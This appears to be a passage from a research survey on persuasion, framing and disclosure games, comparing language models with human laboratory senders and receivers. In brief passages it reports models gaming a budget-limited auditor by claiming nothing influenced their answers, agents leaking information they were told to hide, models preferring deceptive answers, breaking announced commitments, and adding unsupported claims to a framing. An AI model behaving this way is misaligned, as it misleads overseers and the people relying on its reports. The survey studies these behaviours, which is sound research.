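Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence for this explanation in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. An auditor with a limited budget then checked mostly the parts that the model had called important. Because checks are noisy and can only lower the score, a model does better by reporting that nothing mattered. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each possible report,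 the models almost always reported that nothing mattered. When it described only the auditing rule, they adapted to the incentive much less. So when models didn't withhold, it was largely because they hadn't worked out that withholding would raise their score.

The same approach could be tried in The Chameleon by giving each player a list of possible clues, each with the probability that a rival would guess the word from it. If a player then chose vaguer clues, this would indicate that it had been willing to conceal the word but had failed to predict how much its clues would reveal.

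Models sometimes disclose information they were told to hide. In *MAGPIE* (2025), negotiating agents leaked private information even when their instructions listed the items and set penalties for disclosing them. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) reports that in experiments on two families of open models, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

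Whether a model bargains for itself or for someone else may also affect what it discloses. The grocery sellers bargained for themselves and misrepresented their limits. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had 17 open-weight models negotiate on behalf of a person, and they disclosed that person's true limit in 2 to 80 percent of episodes, depending on the model. These models also differed from the grocery sellers in that most were smaller and Liu turned off or limited their reasoning. The scripted opponent responded to a disclosure by offering exactly the limit and refusing to move. When a simple rule-based negotiator added one sentence stating the limit, its share of the possible gains fell from 0.70 to zero. Liu notes that language models often fail to exploit a limit they know, and the informed players in the grocery games failed in the same way, so the same sentence would usually reduce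 the negotiator's share by less against today's models.

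## How receivers update and what wording adds

A persuasion score measures the sender and the receiver together. In Cheng and You's opinion benchmark, the same untrained model scored −0.01 with one receiver and 1.21 with another. Economic theorists avoid this problem by assuming that every receiver follows Bayes' rule, so any two receivers with the same prior and payoffs react alike. They also leave out wording. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, point out that economists could rename the messages "good" and "bad" as *m*₁ and *m*₂ without changing the analysis. In experiments with language models, the messages are real sentences and the receivers are mostly models, so a high score can come from information, from wording or from a receiver that updates badly.

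### The slogan and the discount

Lin and colleagues extended the theory to cover wording in *Information Design with Large Language Models* (September 2025, since revised). They call a message a framing if the sender chooses it before learning the state. For example, a clothing brand picks one slogan for a whole range and then decides which products to discount. Customers can't use the slogan to tell one jacket from another, but it may lead them to expect stylish clothes or durable ones. They can learn about individual products from the discounts, which can depend on the product.

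The game has four steps:

1. The sender chooses a framing *c* and commits to a signalling scheme π.
2. The framing gives the receiver a prior, μ_c, which may differ from the true prior, μ₀.
3. Chance draws the state from μ₀, and the scheme produces a signal *s*.
4. The receiver updates μ_c by Bayes' rule and takes the action that looks best.

The receiver's posterior for state *w* is

μ_c(*w* | *s*) = μ_c(*w*) π(*s* | *w*) / Σ μ_c(*w′*) π(*s* | *w′*),

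where the sum runs over all states *w′*. The receiver therefore handles the signal like a textbook Bayesian but may start from the wrong place. How a framing produces a prior is left open: it could be habit, culture or a sensible inference. Lin and colleagues cite experiments by Ellingsen and colleagues in which people played the same prisoner's dilemma differently when its name was the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The name seemed to change what the players believed rather than what they wanted.

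### A letterhead that changes the best scheme

The letter game shows how the two tools interact. Suppose the professor's department prints "We admit one applicant in twenty" at the top of every letter. One student in three is still strong, but the employer's prior, *q*, may now be higher. The same formula as before gives a best false-report rate of *q*/(1 − *q*) for any *q* up to one half. The professor's payoff is still (1 + 2*f*)/3, because it depends on how many students really are strong.

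| Employer's prior | Professor's payoff if *f* stays at 0.5 | Best *f* | Professor's payoff at best *f* | Employer's true payoff at best *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 (correct) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 | −0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | −0.33 |

Raising the employer's prior to 0.4 helps the professor only if the recommendation scheme also changes. Under the new scheme, the employer believes that half of the recommended students are strong, but the true share is three in seven. The employer therefore expects to break even but loses 0.11 per student. The professor's payoff exceeds the usual maximum of two thirds because that maximum is calculated for an employer with a correct prior. An employer whose prior is too low does slightly better than one with a correct prior, since the professor has to be more honest to persuade it.

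### Why framing alone is hard to optimise

When *f* stays at 0.5, the professor's payoff jumps from 0 to 0.67 as the prior reaches one third. In a courtroom example from Lin and colleagues, the prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 0.66 when the judge's prior of guilt rises from 0.33 to exactly 1/3. (Their description swaps the two states. The numbers fit a prosecutor who always recommends convicting the guilty and recommends convicting the innocent half of the time.) They prove that such jumps are almost unavoidable if the scheme is fixed and at least one signal can occur in every state. A tiny mistake about how people will interpret a slogan can therefore greatly reduce the sender's payoff.

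Finding the best framing for a fixed scheme is also NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for large problems. This holds even if the sender can predict the effect of every framing and can produce any prior. The problem is hard because the same prior has to work with every signal. A belief that makes customers respond well to a discount may put them off at full price.

Choosing the framing and the scheme together is easier. The best payoff then changes smoothly with the prior, as in the table. Lin and colleagues also give an algorithm that does at least as well as the best exact solution, provided the receiver will accept recommendations that are very slightly worse than its best option. Its running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. It is not known whether an exact solution is hard to find. The problem becomes easy if the sender can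 produce any prior and cares only about the receiver's action, because it can then reveal nothing and choose a prior at which the receiver already prefers the action the sender wants. The last row of the table is an example.

### Searching for a better description

Real slogans can't produce every possible prior, so Lin and colleagues used language models to search for good framings. One model writes a framing. Another reads a description of the receiver and predicts the probabilities the receiver would assign after reading the framing. A separate check scores the framing for factual soundness. A standard solver then calculates the best signalling scheme for the predicted prior. The first model is given comments and a score, which is the sender's payoff multiplied by the soundness score, and tries again.

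In the first version of the paper, the sender is a Boston estate agent called Jeremy, and the state is whether a house is good or bad for the buyer and cheap or expensive. For Lilly, a buyer with children, Jeremy's original profile gave him a payoff of 0.33, the same as no framing at all. The best description the search found, which presents him as a fellow dog owner who knows about school districts and big yards, raised the payoff to 0.42. The maximum would be 0.46 if words could produce any prior. For Henry, who likes hiking, the model described Jeremy as a specialist in homes for outdoor enthusiasts. Lin (2026) notes in *Non-Bayesian Information Design* that the model added claims missing from Jeremy's profile. The soundness prompt calls for a middling score for plausible but unsupported expertise, so it discourages such claims without ruling them out.

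The revised version replaces the estate agent with "Himalaya", a clothing brand modelled on Patagonia that wants to reach fashion-conscious shoppers. Its products are either chic or functional, and either durable or not. Starting from Patagonia's own text, Claude Sonnet 4 arrived at the slogan "City Sharp. Mountain Ready." and GPT-5.2 at "Where style meets substance." Claude made bolder changes between attempts and reached the higher score. But GPT-5.2 played the shopper throughout, so the slogans may work better on GPT-5.2 than on real shoppers. The brand's "true" prior also came from a language model.

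Under the paper's payoffs, shoppers who were certain that everything was chic and durable would pay full price for the whole range, which is the brand's best outcome for every product. Shoppers lose heavily by buying functional clothes. These payoffs don't fit Lin and colleagues' claim that the highest possible score requires shoppers to believe that the clothes are almost certainly functional and durable.

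### How people read the same descriptions

For the housing case, Lin and colleagues asked 50 Americans what Henry or Lilly would believe after reading Jeremy's original profile or the optimised one. Their answers moved in the same direction as GPT-4o's, but not as far. A search that relies on GPT-4o would therefore overestimate how much a new description changes readers' beliefs.

For the clothing case, 55 people read Patagonia's text and judged, for each pair of product categories, which was more likely. A Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into probabilities. GPT-5.2's beliefs were very close to these probabilities, and Claude ranked the four categories in the same order. This agreement is encouraging but limited, because the people saw only the starting text. The value of a new slogan depends on how much beliefs change between two texts, and GPT-4o had misjudged that change.

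Pairwise choices are also a doubtful measure of belief, because the result depends on how much people agree as well as on how sure each of them is. If all 55 people thought one category was just slightly more likely than another, they would all choose it, and the Bradley–Terry model would estimate it to be overwhelmingly more likely.

Neither study tested the second half of the theory, in which the receiver combines the framing with a signal. The payoffs come from the solver, which assumes buyers apply Bayes' rule perfectly once they have a prior.

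### Do model receivers follow Bayes' rule?

A receiver that follows Bayes' rule should end up with the same belief whatever order the evidence comes in. Experimenters can therefore test whether a receiver follows the rule by changing the order, without knowing how strong each piece of evidence is. Cheng and colleagues did this with their Old Bailey cases, giving six models the same evidence over three rounds with the most incriminating items either first or last.

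All six models convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues compare this to people who discount later evidence that contradicts their first impression. However, they also report that convictions fell sharply as the weaker evidence arrived, so the models did not ignore it. Neither that fall nor a gap between orders in the early rounds is itself a mistake. After one round, GPT-5 convicted in 87 percent of cases in one order and 22 percent in the other, but it had read different evidence in each. Only a gap after the third round, when the model has read the same evidence in both orders, violates Bayes' rule.

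They also calculated the correct posterior for cases in which the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. The larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with it, and the smaller models' beliefs less so. This comparison is harder to interpret because Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the strength of each item, and the receivers didn't see its ratings. A receiver that trusted a witness less than Gemini did would seem to update poorly even if it followed Bayes' rule perfectly.

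The theory also requires a receiver to act on its beliefs. In the housing case, GPT-4o chose to buy on Henry's behalf in 43 of 50 runs when Lin and colleagues asked only for a decision. When it had to state its beliefs first, it chose to buy every time, which was the best choice given those beliefs. Asking a receiver for probabilities can therefore change the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure.

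### What a biased receiver does to the score

Cheng and colleagues describe several standard departures from Bayes' rule, and the letter game shows what they do to a sender's payoff. One is Grether's model, in which

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. A β below 1 means the receiver reacts too little to the message, and an α below 1 means it neglects the prior. In the letter game, the prior odds of a strong student are 1/2 and the likelihood ratio of a recommendation is 1/*f*, so the employer hires if *f* is at most (1/2)^(α/β).

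Another departure is conservatism, in which the receiver's belief is χ times the prior plus (1 − χ) times the Bayesian posterior.

| Employer | Highest *f* that persuades | Professor's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Reacts too little (β = 1/2) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Reacts too much (β = 2) | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Neglects the prior (α = 1/2) | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Conservative (χ = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
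| Very conservative (χ = 0.8) | None | 0 |

A professor who uses the textbook optimal rate of one half earns nothing from an employer who reacts too little. With an employer who reacts too much, the professor can earn more than the textbook maximum, while the employer loses about 0.14 per student. The ranking of two professors can also reverse. With a Bayesian employer, a professor with a rate of 0.25 earns 0.50 and one with a rate of 0.7 earns nothing. With an employer who overreacts, the first still earns 0.50, but the second, who is more dishonest, earns 0.80.

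Telling a model which rule to follow only partly solves the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that large models generally shifted in the direction each rule predicts. When they told GPT-5 to stay close to its prior, the first-round gap between the two orders of evidence shrank from 65 to 24 percentage points, but GPT-OSS-120B's gap grew from 37 to 48 points under the same instruction.

Cheng and colleagues improved the accuracy of small models' beliefs through training. They rewarded three models for matching the belief that a given formula produces, then tested them with more extreme parameters than those used in training. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B's average error fell from 0.24 to 0.18 and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 0.27 to 0.17. An error of that size can still change a decision near a threshold. For example, an employer whose correct belief is 0.6 could report 0.43 and refuse to hire.

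### A receiver that learns from experience

A receiver may also know nothing about the scheme and learn which messages to trust. Lin considers a professor who is honest at first and later recommends everyone. Suppose the employer follows recommendations as long as they have not lost it money overall. After 100 honest letters, it is ahead by about 33. If the professor then recommends all of the next 100 students, the employer loses about 33 and is back to zero. The professor has placed (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3 of the 200 students, the same share as with a binding scheme, without committing to anything.

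In this game the professor can't do better against an employer who breaks even, because the employer needs a strong hire to offset each weak one. But Lin and Yiling Chen of Harvard University proved that in some other games a sender can earn more from a learner than from a Bayesian who knows the scheme. The sender can do this against many common learning methods that respond to average past results, but not against learners that do as well as they would have if they had replaced one action with another every time they used it. In a game with many rounds, a payoff above the one-shot maximum may therefore reflect how the receiver learns.

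### Ten models with more or less information

*Who Should Know What?* (November 2026) removes the sender's choice. The researchers decide what each player knows and put it in the prompt, then watch ten models trade, bargain and bid against copies of themselves. Under coarse information, a player learns something general, such as how the other side ranks the goods or whether a profitable deal exists, while under full information it sees the exact values.

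| Game and measure | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading two goods, share of possible gains | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Auction, share of possible gains | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |
| Bargaining, balance of the deal (0 to 1) | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

In the auctions, full information led every model to ask for more when selling and all but one to offer less when buying. Many pairs who would have gained from trading then failed to trade. Full information was more useful when good deals were harder to find. With ten goods to trade instead of two, it raised GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains from 64 to 80 percent.

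A single decision-maker can ignore extra information and so can't lose by having it, but in a game the other players' behaviour changes too. The losses in the table are therefore not evidence of bad updating. Grok 4.7's lopsided bargains are even close to what theory predicts for players with full information. In the six-message game, whoever starts also makes the last offer, and the other side must accept it or get nothing, so the starter should take almost everything. Grok's sellers took 98.7 percent of the gains when they started and 17.4 percent when they didn't.

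These results show that the same facts can help one model and hurt another, which complicates any comparison of senders based on one receiver. But the facts are true and no player selected them to influence another, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model discounts what an interested party tells it. The wording also changes with the information, since only the full prompts contain the exact figures, and a number may influence a model's answer just because it appears in the prompt.

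### Models in place of people

Human receivers are slow and expensive to recruit, so researchers have tried to replace them with language models. In the 2024 study by Shapira and colleagues, a travel agent sees several reviews of a hotel and shows one to a customer. The agent gains if the customer books, and the customer gains by booking a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. Simple programs, such as one that always favours positive reviews, played the agent, and either people or language models played the customer over several rounds.

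Shapira and colleagues then trained programs to predict what human customers would do. With enough data from customers played by language models, a program predicted people's choices more accurately than one trained on the choices of 110 people, but its probabilities were less reliable. When such a program gives a 70 percent chance of booking, the share of people who book may be noticeably higher or lower. This matters for scoring a sender, because the sender's payoff is the booking rate. Training on both kinds of data gave the best accuracy and the most reliable probabilities.

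Past experience with the agent mattered as well as the review. Models whose choices depended on this history much as people's did produced more useful data than models that reacted mostly to the tone of the current review. Showing the models only the last one or two rounds also made their data less useful.

In a June 2026 study, Cheng and colleagues tried to copy how particular people update. They fitted Grether's two parameters to the verdicts in each of 446 Old Bailey sessions, covering 56,623 cases, and put the formula in a model's prompt. With the formula, the stronger models matched the real verdicts about 5 to 9 percent more often than when the prompt described the judge as a character. The parameters came from verdicts in the same sessions, which may have given the formula an advantage over a general description. Juries decided verdicts at the Old Bailey, so the fitted parameters don't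 simply describe a judge's mind. Still, the result suggests that a researcher who wants a certain kind of receiver should specify how it updates as well as who it is.

### Separating information from wording

An experimenter can isolate the effect of information by keeping the words fixed and changing the scheme. In the letter game, the sender could send only "I recommend this student" or "I do not recommend this student". The experimenter would tell the receiver that the false-report rate is 30 percent in one condition and 70 percent in the other, as in the test suggested earlier for Li and colleagues' employer. Repeating the test with meaningless labels, such as *m*₁ and *m*₂, would show whether the word "recommend" has an effect of its own.

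To isolate the effect of wording, the experimenter would keep the false-report rate at 30 percent and add the same warm paragraph to every recommendation letter. Because the paragraph appears in letters for strong and weak students alike, it gives the employer no information about which are strong. If the employer hires more often, the wording is the cause. Letting a model write a new letter for each student would spoil this test, since its choice of words could reveal something about the student.

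A program that plays the Bayesian employer, as in the scoring method described earlier, gives a baseline for these comparisons. Suppose the sender recommends every strong student and 30 percent of weak ones, and the experiment produces these results:

| Receiver | What it reads | Share of students hired |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated Bayesian | Scheme and label | 53% |
| Language model | Scheme and label | 58% |
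| Language model | Scheme, label and fixed warm paragraph | 65% |
| Person | Scheme, label and fixed warm paragraph | 60% |

When the model is the receiver, information accounts for 53 points of the sender's score, the model's failure to follow Bayes' rule adds 5, and the warm paragraph adds 7. The calculation is less exact for free-form letters because the program must first sort each letter into a category. The details it discards, such as a missed deadline, may be information that a careful reader would rightly use.

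People should read both the plain and the warm versions, because the housing study found that human readers and GPT-4o agreed on the direction of a change but not on its size. If the warm paragraph moves the model by 7 points and people by 2, a sender trained on the model will learn to write warm paragraphs that have little effect on people.

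## Comparison with human senders

Comparing a model with a calculated optimum shows how far it falls short of perfect play, but not whether a person would do better. Economists have run sender-receiver games in laboratories since the 1980s, mostly with students who play for cash. Their results provide a second benchmark, and they show that some behaviour that looks peculiar in models is common in people.

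### The letter game with an urn

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested commitment and checkable evidence in a single experimental design. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. The computer draws a ball, the sender sends a message about it, and the receiver guesses the colour. The receiver earns $2 for a correct guess, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red.

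This game has the same structure as the letter game, with red balls in place of strong students and blue balls in place of weak ones, so the sender's best binding scheme is to report "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones.

Each round has three steps:

1. The sender sets a slider for each colour, which fixes the probability of each message for that colour. The receiver sees this scheme.
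2. The sender learns the colour of the ball and can privately change the probabilities for that colour.
3. The message comes from the announced scheme with probability ρ and from the revised one otherwise. The receiver then guesses.

Fréchette and colleagues set ρ to 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and skipped the second step when ρ was 1. In half the sessions, senders could say "red", "blue" or nothing about any ball. In the other half, they could stay silent but could not misstate a ball's color. The 384 participants were students at New York University. Each played 25 rounds under one set of rules, with a new partner drawn at random each round. With ρ at 0.8, senders could back out of a scheme that usually bound them. None of the model studies of commitment allowed this.

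Theory predicts that commitment leads senders to reveal more information when they can say anything, but less when their messages are checkable. In the first case, commitment makes messages believable. In the second, a sender without commitment has to reveal everything because of unravelling, and commitment allows it to hide something. The best checkable scheme is to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, and say "blue" about the rest. Silence then means red half of the time, which is just enough to persuade the receiver. Few people would think to withhold good news, as this scheme requires.

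### Too little information under one rule, too much under the other

To measure how much a sender reveals, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a perfect Bayesian who knows the sender's strategy. If the sender says "red" about every red ball and about a share *f* of blue ones, this correlation is

√[(1 − *f*) / (1 + 2*f*)] when *f* is at most 1/2, and 0 when it is higher.

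An honest sender therefore scores 1, the optimal scheme scores 0.5, and a sender who overclaims scores 0. The averages below come from the 2019 working paper of the same title by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, and cover the last ten rounds.

| Messages | Chance that the announced scheme applies | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Unrestricted | 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
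| Unrestricted | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Checkable | 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Checkable | 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Checkable | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment raised the score under one rule and lowered it under the other, as predicted. With full commitment, both scores should have been 0.50, but they were 0.34 and 0.77.

In their *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (2022), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego also use a measure that doesn't depend on the receiver's payoffs. They take a Bayesian's average belief that the ball is red when it is red and subtract the average when it is blue. Under the optimal scheme the averages are 1/2 and 1/4, so the predicted difference is 0.25. The observed difference with full commitment and unrestricted messages was 0.30.

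People revealed slightly too much by this measure but too little by the correlation. The two can differ because a message that raises the belief in red only to 0.45 adds to the difference in beliefs without changing the guess. Averages, including a model's average score, can also hide very different behavior. If a third of senders were completely honest and the rest revealed nothing, both measures would equal 0.33, close to the observed values, even though no sender would be playing anything like the optimal scheme.

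In another version, the receiver earned $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red. This receiver should guess red only if the chance of red is at least three quarters, so the best false-report rate falls from one half to one sixth. The difference in beliefs was predicted to rise to 0.63 but reached only 0.42. People became more honest, but by only about a third as much as predicted. One group kept using schemes that would have persuaded the original receiver but not the more demanding one. Changing the receiver's payoffs would be a useful test for language models too, because a model that had memorised the textbook answer would still recommend half of the weak students.

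### Commitment blindness

When ρ is 0.8, the sender has a 0.2 chance of being able to revise its report after the ball is drawn, and it will then say "red" about any blue ball. The optimal sender allows for this by announcing a false-report rate of 3/8, which makes the overall rate 0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2 = 1/2. Fréchette and colleagues used a clustering program to sort people's strategies into four groups. With unrestricted messages, 46 percent of the strategies were close to the optimal one. Another 30 percent were to say "red" about every ball, both in the announced scheme and after the ball was drawn.

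Fréchette and colleagues use the term "commitment blindness" for senders who behaved under commitment as if they had none. A Bayesian receiver would have ignored these senders' messages when they could not be checked. With checkable messages, 33 percent of strategies fitted the same description, but these senders revealed nearly all their information. They disclosed every red ball and stayed silent about blue ones, as a sender without commitment should.

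The same mistake can therefore explain why people revealed too little under one rule and too much under the other. An aversion to lying can't explain both results, because it would make senders more informative under both rules. Fréchette and colleagues also simulated play using four typical strategies for each rule and some random error. The simulation reproduced 70 to 80 percent of the gap between 0.34 and 0.77, but some of that fit is to be expected because the typical strategies came from the same data.

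Some of these senders may have found the sliders confusing. When Fréchette and colleagues removed the option of silence from the game with unrestricted messages and full commitment, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.41, so the task's complexity accounts for part of the shortfall. But they say the game with the demanding receiver was just as complex, and people still adjusted in the right direction.

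People also backed out of their schemes when they could. With unrestricted messages and ρ at 0.8, their announced schemes scored 0.43 and their revised ones 0.02. Language models are therefore not unique in breaking promises as they did in Shi and colleagues' games. The students were not exactly breaking their word, though, since the rules invited them to revise and the receivers knew it.

Receivers took this into account. Under full commitment, they guessed red 40 percentage points more often when the announced scheme implied that red was more likely than not than when it implied the opposite. With ρ at 0.2, the difference was 6 points. By contrast, the models that read the messages in He and colleagues' study mostly accepted the sender's proposal, although nothing enforced the announced scheme.

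### Human receivers reward some extra honesty

A Bayesian receiver switches from guessing blue to guessing red when the chance of red reaches one half, but people as a group switch gradually. In the version without silence, they guessed red 57 percent of the time when the chance was at least one half and 11 percent of the time when it was lower. Most individuals had a fairly consistent threshold, but some demanded too much evidence and others too little.

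The word in the message itself also affected receivers' guesses. When a message implied at least an even chance of red, receivers guessed red 62 percent of the time if it said "red" and 38 percent if it said "blue".

Because receivers switch gradually, a sender gains by giving them stronger evidence than a Bayesian would need. Fréchette and colleagues estimated that with full commitment and unrestricted messages, the best scheme against their actual receivers scores 0.60. By the formula above, this corresponds to a false-report rate of about 0.37 instead of 0.50. With checkable messages, the best scheme scores 0.75, almost the same as the 0.77 that people averaged. Some of what looks like excess honesty in that game was therefore good play, but this doesn't explain why people revealed so little when messages were unrestricted.

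### Keeping quiet about a low number

Jin and colleagues studied the simplest form of disclosure. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. If unravelling were complete, senders would report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would guess 1 when the sender said nothing.

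In the main sessions, 324 people played 45 rounds each. Senders reported a 4 or 5 more than 90 percent of the time and a 3 more than 80 percent of the time. They reported a 2 only 44.5 percent of the time and a 1 only 11 percent of the time.

These rates imply that the numbers senders withheld averaged no more than about 1.9. Receivers who got no feedback were too trusting, guessing 2.24 on average in one group and 2.28 in another. A sender with a 2 therefore did better by staying silent, and senders seemed to know this. When they were asked afterwards what receivers had guessed, their answers averaged 2.27 and 2.14.

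Receivers went wrong because they misjudged senders. Those without feedback thought that senders had reported a 2 only about 27 percent of the time. If they had been right, more of the withheld numbers would have been 2s, and silence would have been less of a bad sign. People who alternated between the two roles were still good at withholding numbers and poor at interpreting silence. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten, receivers still lost about as large a share of their possible earnings.

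In sessions where players learned the secret number after every round, this feedback helped receivers guess lower over time, and by the last 15 rounds their guesses after silence were almost right. A language model that starts each game in a new conversation can't learn this way. The receivers in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment, who barely lowered their estimates when a sender left something out, should therefore be compared with people who get no feedback.

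### Picking the best evidence out of fifty

Senders often have far more evidence than they can show. For example, a job applicant may have had ten managers but need only one reference. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose which evidence to show.

An urn is red or yellow with equal probability and contains balls marked A, B, C and D. In a red urn, 45 percent of the balls are As and 10 percent are Ds. In a yellow urn, these shares are reversed. The sender sees the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and may show the receiver either one ball or up to three. The sender can't fake a ball. The receiver states the probability that the urn is red, and the sender earns more when this probability is higher.

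An A is good evidence if the sender had only one ball to show. The chance of red is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. But suppose the sender had *N* balls and shows an A whenever it has one. The chance of red is then

(1 − 0.55^*N*) / [(1 − 0.55^*N*) + (1 − 0.90^*N*)].

With 10 balls this is about 0.60, and with 50 it is 0.50, because nearly every sender with a yellow urn also has an A. The receiver therefore learns almost nothing from seeing a real A ball.

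Farina and colleagues ran the experiment with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. Senders who had no choice of balls showed only about two-thirds of those they could have shown. Senders with 10 or 50 to choose from almost always showed as many as the rules allowed and picked favourable ones. Receivers were more sceptical when senders had more choice, but not sceptical enough. After seeing an A, they put the chance of red at 0.82 on average when the sender had one ball and at 0.64 when the sender had 50.

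The table uses the same kind of correlation as the earlier experiment. "Revealed by senders" assumes a receiver who responds perfectly to the senders' actual behaviour, and "received" uses the real receivers' answers.

| Balls shown, at most | Balls available | Predicted | Revealed by senders | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
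| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Senders with 50 balls revealed much more than predicted, largely because of a minority of them. When senders could show three balls out of 50, 71 percent showed the best ones whatever the colour of the urn. Another 17 percent did so only when the urn was red and held back their As when it was yellow, apparently because showing them would mislead the receiver. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse. They earned an average of 51 points per round, compared with 65 for the majority.

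This aversion can't be a dislike of lying, since every ball is genuine. Many earlier disclosure experiments could not detect it because theory predicted full disclosure, so senders could only reveal less than predicted. The result also complicates the case for mandatory disclosure. In the one-ball game, a deception-averse sender with a yellow urn may hide an A, which makes messages more informative. When Farina and colleagues simulated a rule requiring senders to show the ball, the correlation stayed at 0.32. It rose to 0.34 if the rule also made receivers' answers correct on average.

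A similar experiment could test for the same restraint in a language model. The experimenter would give the model a large pool of true facts, including some that suggest the wrong state, and compare the facts it shows in the good state and the bad state. A model that picks the most flattering facts in both states would be doing what most of the students did.

### A contest between o3 and people

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, July 2025) introduced MindGames, a game in which people and language models play the same sender role. The game tests whether a player can plan a conversation using theory of mind, the ability to understand what others believe and want. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, February 2026) extended the game.

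The receiver must choose one of three proposals, say for regulating AI. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts about their effects. The sender knows all nine, including four that the receiver does not know. The sender wants the receiver to choose proposal A, but the receiver initially prefers C.

Suppose the receiver gives a proposal one point for each effect it likes and takes one away for each it dislikes. If two proposals tie, it stays with the one it preferred at first. A typical game could go like this:

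| What the receiver has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also, C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also, B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The sender wins by revealing the two facts in the middle rows and keeping quiet about B. Saying nothing leaves the receiver with C, and saying everything leads it to B. A sender who reveals facts at random rarely wins. After *n* random draws, with repeats allowed, the chance of having revealed both useful facts and neither harmful one is

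(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*],

which is never more than 7.5 percent.

In half of the games, the sender could see what the receiver knew and valued, and in the other half the sender had to ask. Moore and colleagues ran three experiments with different receivers. The first used a "rational bot", a program that answers questions truthfully, never volunteers information and changes its choice only if new facts justify it. The second used people who had been given a set of values to act on, and the third used people with their own values. The model was o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from April 2025.

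| Receiver | Receiver's knowledge and values | o3 won | People won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

o3 outperformed human senders in every experiment when senders were shown the receiver's mental state. When that information was hidden, people did clearly better than o3 at persuading a bot, but the two experiments with human receivers found no statistically significant difference.

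### Why o3 failed against the bot

The bot would have told o3 everything it needed if asked. When the information was hidden, o3 asked the bot 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people. But it revealed 5.3 facts, while people revealed 2.5. By the formula above, revealing five facts at random wins 7.4 percent of games, so o3's 6 percent is about what a sender who ignored the answers would get. Most of the risk comes from revealing too much, since five random facts include at least one harmful one 72 percent of the time.

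When the same information was on the screen from the start, o3 usually found the right pair of facts, so it could do the arithmetic. It seems to have had trouble working out what information it still needed and waiting until it had it. The earlier paper's results also suggest this. People asked about everything the bot knew and wanted in about 40 percent of games, while none of the models did so in more than 23 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview, the main model in that study, won 78 percent of games when the information was shown but did worse than people when it was hidden.

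Moore and colleagues suggest that people have a causal model of other minds, whereas o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive strategies. They acknowledge other explanations, including poor multi-step planning, losing track of what has been said, and a mismatch with an unusually unhelpful partner. The figures don't show which explanation is right. They also come from a model that several stronger generations have since replaced, so current models may well have overcome the problem.

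### Why o3 did better against people

o3 did not become a more careful planner with human receivers. In the second experiment it asked only 0.4 questions per game when the information was hidden, and still revealed 4.4 facts. Moore and colleagues fed the facts from those conversations to the bot to see what it would have chosen. o3 would have won 2 percent of the games instead of 51, and human senders would have won 2 percent instead of 34.

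People differ from the bot in ways that help a sender. They volunteer what they want, for example by asking which plan is best for the environment, so the sender needs to ask less. They may also respond to rhetoric. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, an attempt to change what the receiver values instead of what it knows.

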